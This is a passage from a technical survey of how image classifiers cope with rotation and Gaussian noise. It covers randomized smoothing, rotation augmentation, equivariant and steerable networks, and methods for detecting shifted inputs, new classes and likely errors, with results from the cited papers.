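A larger N gives the stored mean more weight, and the variance is calculated the same way. Batches that mix clean and noisy images are also a problem, because the same statistics are applied to both. Vision transformers usually use layer normalization, which works on each image separately and has no stored averages to replace. Nado and colleagues also reported mixed results with pretrained networks and less benefit under natural shifts.

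Rotating an image barely changes its brightness and contrast, so new means and variances are unlikely to help much. They can rescale a feature, but they cannot turn the filters in later layers to match the new arrangement of strokes.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomized smoothing also uses Gaussian noise, for a different purpose. The standard version comes from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, and it turns a noise-trained network into a classifier whose predictions provably withstand small changes:

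1. Make many copies of the test image, each with fresh, unclipped noise at level σ.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common class.
3. Use the counts to find a lower bound p on the chance that a noisy copy gets this class. If p is not above one half, give no guarantee.
4. Otherwise, certify the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

No change to the image shorter than R can alter the majority class. The formula gives the distance to a flat boundary, which is the worst case because moving the image towards it reduces the majority's share faster than any other shape would. Even then, the share only falls to one half after a distance of R. Since p comes from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the user sets that chance in advance.

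With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.90 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. If 100,000 copies all agree and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error, p is about 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by about 5.5, so the certificate doesn't cover even the noise in CIFAR-10-C. The certificate guarantees that no change within the radius alters the prediction, but accuracy in noise is an average over larger random changes and has to be measured.

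The certificate also does not cover rotation, because a small movement can change many pixels. Moving a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6.3. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

### Training on rotated images

Rotating each training image by a random angle is the equivalent of noise training for rotation. Engstrom and colleagues rotated training images by up to 30° and also shifted them, using the same ranges as in their tests.

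They also tried a harder version called worst-of-ten training. For each image, the program draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift, runs the network on all ten, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. Searching the full grid of combinations would find worse cases but take far more computation.

| Dataset | Training transformations | Unchanged images | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Worst rotation and shift |
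|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 99.53% | 99.34% | 98.23% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | worst of ten | 99.48% | 99.39% | 98.62% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 90.02% | 91.14% | 76.33% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.33% | 81.82% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | random | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% | 52.76% |

On the small datasets, training on randomly rotated images is nearly enough to handle random rotations. It raised accuracy on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images from 75% to 91%, close to the ordinary network's 92.6% on upright images. Accuracy at each image's worst angle within 30° rose from 25% to only 76%, so the network still misclassified about one image in four at some angle in that range.

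The networks trained on random transformations did slightly worse on unchanged CIFAR-10 images than on rotated ones, and on ImageNet they lost 10 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged images. This may be because such training almost never includes a perfectly upright, centred image with no black corners. But that does not explain why the ImageNet network trained on the worst of ten random transformations lost no accuracy on unchanged images.

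Networks can lose accuracy when the corners of rotated images are filled differently than they were in training. Alternating between black and mirrored corners during training largely removed this loss. One network trained this way scored 91.0% under random rotation and shift with black filling and 91.3% with mirror filling.

Training against adversarial pixel changes did not protect the network from rotation. On CIFAR-10, random rotation lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 17.4 points and that of the ordinary one by 17.3.

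### Voting over turned copies

Networks misclassify many images only at scattered angles, so a network that gets an image wrong as given may well get it right after a small further rotation. Engstrom and colleagues used this at test time by classifying several copies of each image, with random rotations of up to 15° and small shifts, and taking the most common label.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unchanged images | With voting | Worst rotation and shift | With voting |
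|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 80.37% | 2.82% | 7.85% |
| Random rotations up to 30° | 90.02% | 92.70% | 58.90% | 69.65% |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 91.34% | 93.38% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 91.00% | 93.40% | 71.15% | 81.52% |

Voting helps only a network that can already handle rotated images. It lowered the ordinary network's score on upright images by 12 points, because the rotated copies were harder for that network to classify than the original. For the networks trained on rotated images, voting more than recovered what they had lost on upright images, which fits the idea that upright images were unfamiliar to them.

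The share of votes for the winning label could also measure confidence, as agreement between models does in an ensemble, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

### Building rotation into the convolution

Augmentation makes a network learn the same feature separately at every angle. An equivariant network has the repetition built in. If R rotates an image and f is the part of the network that computes features, equivariance means

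```
f(R x) = R′ f(x)     for every image x
```

where R′ is a known rearrangement of the features. Invariance is the special case in which R′ changes nothing, so f(R x) = f(x). Classification usually needs invariance at the end, but the layers before it still need to know which way each part is facing.

Cohen and Welling introduced the best-known design in 2016, and Quiroga and colleagues describe how it works. The first layer applies each learned filter in four orientations. Take a filter that detects an L-shaped corner and an image patch that contains one:

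```
patch       filter at 0°   at 90°    at 180°   at 270°
1 0 0         1 0 0        1 1 1      1 1 1     0 0 1
1 0 0         1 0 0        1 0 0      0 0 1     0 0 1
1 1 1         1 1 1        1 0 0      0 0 1     1 1 1

response:       5            3          2         3
```

If you rotate the patch 90° clockwise, it matches the second filter and the responses become 3, 5, 3, 2, which are the same four numbers moved one place along. Over a whole image, the responses also move to their new positions, and R′ is the rearrangement that combines both changes.

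The next layer receives four maps for each feature, one per orientation, so its filter F has four slices. To turn this filter, the network has to rotate every slice and also move the slices along by one place. Its output for orientation k is

```
y_k = Σ_n [F_(n−k) turned by k quarter turns] * x_n     (n − k counted modulo 4)
```

where * is ordinary convolution and x_n is the incoming map for orientation n. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a network whose channels represent rotations, layers of this form are equivariant and no other form of convolutional layer is.

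Keeping the four maps separate lets later layers recognize an arrangement of strokes. In a 7, the bar and the slanted stroke meet at a particular angle. A layer that immediately took the maximum over orientations would record that both strokes were present but lose the angle between them. With separate maps, a filter can respond to the whole arrangement, and its rotated versions respond to the same arrangement in a rotated 7.

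After the last convolution, the network pools over positions and takes the maximum over the four orientations. In the corner example, this gives 5 for both the upright patch and the turned one. A quarter turn only reorders the values that go into the maximum, so the class scores are identical, provided the pooling in earlier layers also treats the grid symmetrically.

The exact result holds only for quarter turns. In *Oriented Response Networks*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2017) used eight orientations, 45° apart. They turned a 3×3 filter by moving its eight outer weights one place around the ring, which is only approximately a rotation. They also tried replacing the final maximum with a step that shifts the values cyclically until the largest comes first. Both 5, 3, 2, 3 and 3, 5, 3, 2 then become 5, 3, 2, 3, so the result is still invariant but keeps all four numbers.

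### Steerable filters

Finer angles call for filters that can turn by any amount without a clumsy shuffling of pixels. Steerable filters do this by combining a few fixed patterns. In the simplest case, if G_x responds to a change in brightness from left to right and G_y to a change from bottom to top, the filter for a change at angle t is

```
G_t = cos(t) G_x + sin(t) G_y
```

A filter oriented at 30° can be written as 0.87 G_x + 0.50 G_y, where G_x and G_y are fixed filters. The network learns only the coefficients, and rotating the filter changes them by a known rule. Weiler and Cesa gave a general treatment in 2019 that covers rotations and reflections of the plane. Sampling on a pixel grid still introduces small errors at most angles.

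Cheng and colleagues use more elaborate patterns of the same kind and keep only the smoothest. On rotated MNIST, a network with three patterns per 5×5 filter scored 97.95%, about the same as a network with 14. Filters made only of smooth patterns respond less to fine detail, which might also help against Gaussian noise, but they did not test this.

### Results on rotated digits

The table compares error rates for ordinary networks and equivariant networks with eight orientations. The networks from Zhou and colleagues use the alignment step, and those from Cheng and colleagues use steerable filters.

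| Work | Training digits | Test angles | Ordinary | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 50,000 rotated | full circle | 2.82% | 1.42% |
| Zhou and colleagues | the same, each in eight orientations | full circle | 2.19% | 1.12% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10,000 rotated | full circle | 4.34% | 2.25% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10,000 rotated | full circle | 4.33% | 2.04% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5,000 rotated | full circle | 5.96% | 3.21% |
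| Cheng and colleagues | 10,000 upright | up to 60° | 30.39% | 17.64% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 50,000 upright | full circle | 56.28% | 16.21% |

With rotated training digits, equivariance roughly halved the error. The two groups agree closely where their experiments overlap, at 10,000 digits.

The last row is the real test of covariate shift, and the final step was essential there. When Zhou and colleagues left out both alignment and pooling, the eight-orientation network had an error of 58.98%, no better than the ordinary network. Its convolutional features rotated with the digit, but its classifying layers had been trained only on features from upright digits. With alignment but only four orientations, the error was 27.92%.

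Cheng and colleagues' network doesn't end with a rotation-invariant step, which probably explains much of its remaining error. Retraining its last two layers raised accuracy from 82.36% to 97.68% on digits rotated by up to 60°.

An error of 16% is still high. A network that handled every 45° turn perfectly would only have to handle a remaining rotation of at most 22.5°, and ordinary MNIST networks have error rates of about 4% to 7% on rotations of up to 30°. Some of the difference may arise because the 3×3 filters are rotated only approximately.

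Quiroga and colleagues found that Cohen and Welling's equivariant design, with about half its usual number of parameters, was not significantly more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than an ordinary network trained on rotated images. The large ordinary networks that Kim and colleagues trained on rotated digits had errors of 0.39% and 0.51%, lower than any in the table. Equivariance therefore doesn't seem necessary for high accuracy when the network is large and there are many rotated training images. It is useful when there are few training images, the network must be small, or the training set has no rotated images. Zhou and colleagues' eight-orientation network had 31% as many parameters as the ordinary network and took about as long to train.

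Another alternative is a spatial transformer, which adds a small network that estimates the angle and turns the image upright before classification. Zhou and colleagues' version, trained on upright digits, had an error of 55.59% on rotated ones, hardly better than no correction. The angle estimator is an ordinary convolutional network, and upright digits give it no examples of rotation to correct.

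Most published gains on CIFAR-10 are on upright images. Zhou and colleagues lowered the error of a Wide ResNet from 3.89% to 2.98% with half the parameters, and on CIFAR-100 from 18.85% to 16.15%. These results are good evidence that building rotation into a network need not harm accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they do not measure protection from rotation. A better measure of that is the 75.8% accuracy that Du and colleagues' ring-shaped filters reached on fully rotated CIFAR-10 after training on upright images.

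### When orientation carries the answer

A fully invariant network cannot use orientation, even when the label depends on it. Zhou and colleagues showed this in another experiment, where they put oriented filters into the angle estimator of a spatial transformer and trained it on digits rotated by up to 90° either way. With oriented features, the digits' angles had a spread of 0.40 after correction, and the classification error was 2.43%. Adding the alignment step, which makes the features invariant, raised the spread to 0.75 and the error to 3.61%, slightly worse than with an ordinary estimator. If the spreads are in radians, the spread before correction was about 0.91. The invariant version therefore corrected very little, because its features had discarded the angle it was supposed to estimate.

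The loss is smaller for 6 and 9 because handwriting usually contains other clues that distinguish them. On upright MNIST, training on all angles lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by 1 to 2 points in Quiroga and colleagues' tests, while Zhou and colleagues' aligned network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. It is safer to match the range of training angles to the task. A camera that tilts by at most 30° never turns a 6 into a 9, so training on ±30° preserves the difference between them.

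### Whether better accuracy improves calibration

Higher accuracy limits how overconfident a network can be. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Sarkar and colleagues tested was 44.8% accurate in Gaussian noise, so its gap could be as large as 55.2 points. A noise-trained network with 92.7% accuracy can have a gap of at most 7.3 points.

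Calibration can still be poor within that limit. The network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25 fitted its noisy training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only 62.2% of test images with the same level of noise. Its confidence on those test images could be far above 62%, but this is a prediction, because Ford and colleagues do not report its calibration.

The evidence for AugMix is more direct. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it lowered calibration error on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. They use root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each confidence group before averaging, so large gaps count more than they do in ECE. Zhang and colleagues also found that AugMix improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C, but it made calibration worse under natural shifts.

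An exactly invariant network gives an image and its rotated copy the same logits, which augmentation does not guarantee. Its accuracy, confidence and ECE are therefore the same on the rotated test set as on the upright one. Rotation adds no overconfidence, and a temperature fitted on upright images remains correct. However, any existing overconfidence also remains. If the network classifies an upright 4 as a 9 with 99% confidence, it does so at every angle covered by the invariance. For the four-rotation design, those angles are the quarter turns. At angles in between, the logits can change, and the design does not ensure that confidence falls as accuracy does.

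The main rotation experiments, by Engstrom, Zhou, Cheng, Quiroga and their respective colleagues, report accuracy or error rates but not calibration. A useful test would measure expected calibration error at each angle for an ordinary network, one trained on rotated images and an equivariant one, with the same temperature fitted on upright digits for all three.

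## Detecting shifted inputs, new classes and likely errors

Even the best-trained networks misclassify some rotated and noisy images, so a classifier is safer with a detector that flags possibly unreliable predictions. The detector usually gives each image a score and flags the prediction when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers use such detectors for several tasks, and the right output for one task can be wrong for another.

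### Three tasks and one rotated 7

Shift detection means noticing that an image has been rotated, made noisy or otherwise altered, a change called covariate shift. A factory might use it to learn that a camera has come loose, even if the classifier still works. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats shift detection as a task in itself and scores corrupted ImageNet photographs with a model of what ordinary images look like.

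New-class detection means recognizing when an image belongs to none of the training classes, as when a digit classifier is given a photograph of a shoe. Such a change in the inputs is called semantic shift. Error detection means predicting whether the classifier's label is wrong, whatever the cause.

| Image sent to a digit classifier | Altered? | New class? | Wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 7, classified as 7 | no | no | no |
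| 7 rotated by 15°, classified as 7 | yes | no | no |
| 1 on its side, classified as 7 | yes | no | yes |
| Upright 4, classified as 9 | no | no | yes |
| Shoe, classified as 2 | no | yes | yes |

A shift detector should flag the 7 rotated by 15°, but a new-class detector should accept it. An error detector should also accept it, because this network classified it correctly. If another network labels the same image as a 1, that network's error detector should reject it.

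For new-class detection, each AUROC value below is the chance that the detector scores an image from a known class as more familiar than one from a new class. For error detection, it is the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one.

### Softmax and energy scores

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017 as a baseline for detecting both errors and new classes. The main alternative is the energy, −ln Σ exp(z_k), which some recalibration methods also use. Inputs with low energy are treated as familiar.

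Unlike confidence, energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the confidence unchanged and lowers the energy by 10. The two are linked by

```
ln(confidence) = highest logit + energy
```

Here is a made-up example with three classes. The classifier knows cats but not foxes, and it labels all three images as cats.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
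|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.00 |
| Fox | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | −5.07 |
| Noisy cat | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | −4.17 |

With either score, any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the noisy cat, although the classifier has labelled the cat correctly.

Real networks can behave this way because noise and unfamiliar objects affect the features similarly. Kang and colleagues found that corrupted images tend to weaken the signals in a network's later layers. An image of a fox may also weaken them, because it only partly matches the patterns for cats and dogs. Both scores measure how strongly the network responds, so neither can be used to tell why the response is weak. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that every new-class detector it tested also reacted to the covariate shifts in ImageNet-C.

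Inputs from new classes can also get scores like those of known classes. Most of Ovadia and colleagues' MNIST networks confidently labelled letters as digits, and Hein and colleagues proved that networks can give high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

### Whether to accept a noisy image

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a noisy image of a known class, such as a cat. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, the first work to include covariate shift in these tests was Generalized ODIN, a method from 2020. Its evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution, so a detector was expected to flag a noisy cat just as it would a fox, a class absent from the training data.

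In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued that this contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training images. In their full-spectrum test, the detector should accept both clean and corrupted images from known classes and reject only new classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) adopted the same rule in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, noting that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog.

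Their formal definition fits this rule poorly. Under that definition, a distribution is out-of-distribution if almost all of its images fall where the training distribution has almost none. Clean CIFAR photographs very rarely contain as much speckle as noise with σ = 0.1 adds, so noisy CIFAR images seem to count as out-of-distribution, even though the full-spectrum rule treats them as in-distribution.

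Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the detector should reject exactly the images the deployed classifier gets wrong. These are all images from new classes, plus misclassified images from known classes, whether clean or corrupted. They point out that rejecting all covariate-shifted images makes sense only if the classifier gets them all wrong, and accepting them all only if it gets them all right.

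The difference between detecting shifted inputs and detecting likely errors matters for Gaussian noise. Sarkar and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 44.8% accurate on noisy images. Accepting every noisy image would let through 552 wrong labels per 1,000 images, while rejecting every one would discard 448 correct labels. Their noise-trained network was 92.7% accurate, so accepting every image would let through 73 wrong labels per 1,000.

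Averly and Chao's rule suits anyone who acts on individual predictions, because it depends on whether each predicted label is right. However, the detector's correct output for an image then depends on the classifier, which makes detectors harder to compare across networks. Full-spectrum tests are narrower but still useful, because they measure whether a new-class detector wrongly flags damaged images as new classes.

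Averly and Chao tested their rule on ImageNet classifiers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified ordinary images. No single score was best at detecting every kind of image that should be rejected. Softmax confidence detected misclassified images well, often better than newer scores, including when the images were covariate-shifted. On shifted images, more robust classifiers made errors that were easier to detect. Improving a classifier's robustness may therefore reduce its errors and make the remaining ones easier to detect, although these experiments do not show whether this holds on CIFAR.

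### What happens when corrupted images count as known

Yang and colleagues ran full-spectrum tests for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the known images were only MNIST digits, softmax confidence separated them from notMNIST letters with an AUROC of 0.888. Adding 35,330 digits from SVHN and USPS (scanned postal digits) to the known images lowered the AUROC to 0.325, which means that a letter usually had higher confidence than a digit. If both tests used the same LeNet and weighted every digit equally, an added digit had higher confidence than a letter only about 17% of the time.

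These low scores may not all be mistakes. A LeNet trained on MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers. Averly and Chao's rule would reward low confidence on those images, but the full-spectrum test penalizes it.

On the standard test, without the added digits, Yang and colleagues separated MNIST from notMNIST with an AUROC of 0.998 using only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in the network's first layer. These statistics reflect contrast and texture but very little about shape. This result is more worrying because it shows that a method can score nearly perfectly on this benchmark without recognizing any digit or letter.

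Their own method, called SEM, tries to remove this influence of image style:

```
SEM(x) = ln p(features from the last layers) − ln p(first-layer means and deviations)
```

Each p comes from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the training images. If noise lowers both terms by the same amount, their difference stays the same. The method assumes that content and style vary independently and that the first-layer numbers capture only style.

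For CIFAR-10, the known inputs were ordinary test images, CIFAR-10-C images, and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18.

| New-class images | Softmax confidence | Energy | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.702 | 0.639 | 0.747 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.729 | 0.680 | 0.768 |
| MNIST | 0.670 | 0.546 | 0.757 |
| Textures | 0.742 | 0.686 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.741 | 0.684 | 0.789 |

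For a rough comparison, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, counted only clean CIFAR-10 images as known and measured an AUROC of 0.853 on CIFAR-100 for both softmax confidence and energy. They used different networks from Yang and colleagues, who also counted the ImageNet photographs as known, so corruption may explain only part of the difference.

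SEM has the highest AUROC in every row of the table, but it is still far from practical. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, it also accepts 87% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 89% for softmax confidence and 84% for energy. Subtracting the style term helps less than expected from the formula. On the digit tests with notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it raised the average AUROC from 0.873 for the last-layer term alone to 0.885. It helped more on photographs and textures, raising the average from 0.608 to 0.697.

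Zhang, Yang and colleagues later found full-spectrum detection difficult for every method they tried, but they tested it only on ImageNet. Their CIFAR benchmarks use clean known images. Neither group reports results for Gaussian noise alone or includes rotation among the shifts in its known images.

### Rotation prediction

Another way to detect unfamiliar images is to give the network a second task. In rotation prediction, the training program turns each image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the network learns to identify the turn. The program knows which turn it applied, so this task needs no human labels. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained one shared network with two final layers, one for the object class and one for the angle:

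```
loss = −ln p(class | x) + (1/4) Σ_r −ln p(r | x turned by r)
```

To recognize that a horse is upside down, the network must learn where a horse's legs and head normally are. It has not learned this for a new kind of object, so its angle predictions should be less certain. This gives a detection score:

```
familiarity(x) = (1/4) Σ_r p(r | x turned by r)
```

If the network gives the four correct angles probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.25.

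Golan and El-Yaniv introduced this approach to anomaly detection in 2018, using shifts and flips as well as rotations. They trained a network only to identify which transformation had been applied to an image, without object labels. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues combined rotation prediction with ordinary classification and reported better robustness and uncertainty estimates.

The score works poorly for objects with no clear upright position. A handwritten 0 looks much the same after any quarter turn, so a network cannot reliably identify the angle even though it recognizes the digit well. A new object can also have a high score if it shares features with the training objects that show which way is up, such as wheels or legs.

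A rotated test image can get a low score even if the network recognizes orientation perfectly. If a photograph of a horse arrives already turned by 90°, such a network will label the four copies 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. The score is computed against the labels 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so it falls to nearly zero. This is correct for shift detection but a false alarm for new-class detection, because the image still shows a horse. Gaussian noise leaves the orientation unchanged and can lower the score only by making the features harder to recognize.

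### Repeated queries with altered copies

Rotated and noisy copies can also test whether a prediction is stable. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, did so for online classifiers that return a label without any probability:

1. Submit the original image and record the label.
2. Submit many randomly altered copies.
3. Calculate p, the share of copies that get the same label as the original.
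4. Convert p to a confidence with the formula below, using a value of a fitted on labelled images.

```
confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−a Φ⁻¹(p)))
```

The formula assumes a flat decision boundary. With Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹(p) is then the image's distance from the boundary divided by σ, as in randomized smoothing, and the factor a converts this scaled distance into a logit gap. If a = 2, agreement on 45 of 50 copies gives a confidence of 0.93, and agreement on 30 gives 0.62.

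Pitas and Arbel fitted a on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and tested the method on the other 9,000, with 50 copies of each image.

| Network | ECE, noisy copies | ECE, rotated copies | AUROC, noisy copies | AUROC, rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.651 | 0.875 |

Rotated copies gave better calibration and much better error detection than noisy ones. Accuracy with rotated copies was less than 1 percentage point lower than with a single query.

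Pitas and Arbel attribute the weaker results for noise to the conversion formula, which poorly describes how noise acts inside the network. When they learned a better conversion on CIFAR-10 and applied it to CIFAR-100, noisy copies matched or beat the best alternative. The formula could explain the difference in calibration, but probably not the difference in AUROC, because any formula that always gives higher confidence for a higher p ranks the images in the same order. The difference in AUROC is more likely to arise because mild noise changes few labels, so many images tie at full agreement.

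The baseline is also very weak because it assigns 100% confidence to every prediction, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. The comparison shows that repeated queries help when a service hides its probabilities, but it does not show that they work better than softmax confidence.

### Consistency compared with confidence

Kalita and Singh tested whether stability adds anything when softmax confidence is available. They altered each image in six mild ways: a 2° rotation, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, blur, JPEG compression, and small increases in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score is

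```
consistency = ½ × (share of altered copies that keep the label)
            + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)
```

The 2° rotation changes small images little or not at all, because it copies the nearest pixel. On a 28×28 image, even the corner pixels move by less than half a pixel in each direction, so the image stays the same. Kalita and Singh saw this on retinal scans of that size, and the same would happen on MNIST. On a CIFAR image, only pixels within about two pixels of the edge move, yet the rotation changed 9.8% of the CIFAR-10 predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet with a retrained final layer.

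A short proof suggests why consistency might add little to confidence. Define the margin as the highest logit minus the second highest, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The label can change only if

```
margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖
```

If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, the margin between the top two is 3. The smallest change that makes these two equal lowers the first by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5. The length of this change is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12, which is the margin divided by √2.

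A label change therefore depends on the margin, which the network already provides, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits of correct and incorrect predictions move differently when the original logits are the same. Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins on clean images from four datasets and found that the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

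The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The pretrained networks in the table had only their last layer retrained, while the other 14 were trained fully on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Networks | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 pretrained | 0.802 | 0.883 |
| Kalita and Singh's own corruptions | 4 pretrained | 0.737 | 0.815 |
| Clean | 14 fully trained | 0.904 | 0.920 |
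| Official CIFAR-10-C, 19 types | 14 fully trained | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Consistency was worse at finding errors in all four tests, though only slightly on the official files. It also needed seven passes through the network per image, which made it 8 to 15 times slower. The extra passes were more useful for averaging confidence. On clean images, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939 for the 14 fully trained networks, compared with 0.920 for a single pass.

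The order changed on the four noise types in CIFAR-10-C (Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse), where the AUROC for consistency was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than for the margin. Mean confidence on these images exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average, the largest gap of any corruption family.

Blur was the most useful alteration on noisy images. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if the predicted label then changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. Two images with the same logits can therefore respond differently to blurring, depending on whether the object or the noise produced those logits.

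Using this advantage in practice is difficult. Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on confidence and consistency together, then measured how much consistency improved its AUROC on noisy images:

| Images used to train the combined detector | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same noise type | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other noise types | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
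| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

The combined detector needs labelled noisy images to learn when to rely on consistency. Training the classifier on these images too would prevent many of the errors.

Consistency gave mixed results in detecting new classes. For SVHN, a consistency score based only on adding faint noise had an AUROC of 0.910, slightly higher than the 0.890 for softmax confidence. For CIFAR-100, softmax confidence was slightly better, at 0.853 to 0.846. Confidence was much better at detecting shifted data in general. When thresholds were chosen on some corruptions and tested on others, confidence reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for consistency.

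Kalita and Singh also use the margin inequality to guarantee stable predictions. For each unlabelled image, they take the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ over the six alterations, then set a threshold near the 95th percentile of these values. For a new image from the same distribution, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and an alteration still changes its predicted label is at most 5%. The guarantee held in every run, but with the pretrained convolutional networks, only 1.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images had margins above the threshold. On corrupted images, the share was between 0.02% and 0.8%, and the guarantee no longer formally applies because the distribution has changed.

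### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a batch of new, unlabeled images is to use its mean confidence. The error of this estimate is exactly the overconfidence gap, so for Kalita and Singh's 14 networks it would overestimate accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C noise types by 38 percentage points on average.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses clean labelled images to correct for part of this error. If a classifier is 95% accurate on clean held-out images, the method sets a threshold at the confidence level that 95% of those images exceed, say 0.70. If only 60% of the new images exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The method works when the share of images above the threshold falls by about as much as accuracy does. If noise produces many wrong predictions with confidence above 0.70, the estimate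 will still be too high.

Kalita and Singh found a mean error of 4.9 points for this method and 9.1 points for mean confidence on their own CIFAR-10 corruptions. When they used consistency instead of confidence for the threshold, the error rose to 12.4 points. They do not report the errors for noise alone.

Deng and colleagues used rotation prediction for the same purpose. They made 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, including 75 from CIFAR-10-C, and measured classification accuracy and rotation-prediction accuracy on each. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.977. A straight line fitted to these results can estimate classification accuracy on new images from rotation-prediction accuracy, which needs no human labels.

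On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set for the same ten classes, the method estimated an accuracy of 91.89%. The true accuracy was 88.15%, so the estimate was off by nearly 4 points even without artificial corruption. The method would fail badly if every new image were turned by 90°, because rotation accuracy could then be close to zero even if the classifier still recognized some of the objects.

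All of these estimates require images from the new conditions. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tried to predict which CIFAR-10 networks would lose the least accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P before seeing any of those images. They used measures computed on the original data, such as how sharply the loss rises after a small change to the weights. Some measures helped, but which ones depended on the network design and the type of shift, and a measure that worked on clean test images did not necessarily work on altered ones.

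They also caution that a network can lose little accuracy and still be inaccurate. A network that scores 60% on its training images and 55% on corrupted ones has a gap of 5 points, while one that scores 99% and 80% has a gap of 19 points but is more accurate on the corrupted images. Clean accuracy may be enough to rank networks by their accuracy on corrupted images when the networks differ widely. Kalita and Singh found a correlation of 0.99 between the clean and corrupted rankings of 13 pretrained networks of different designs.
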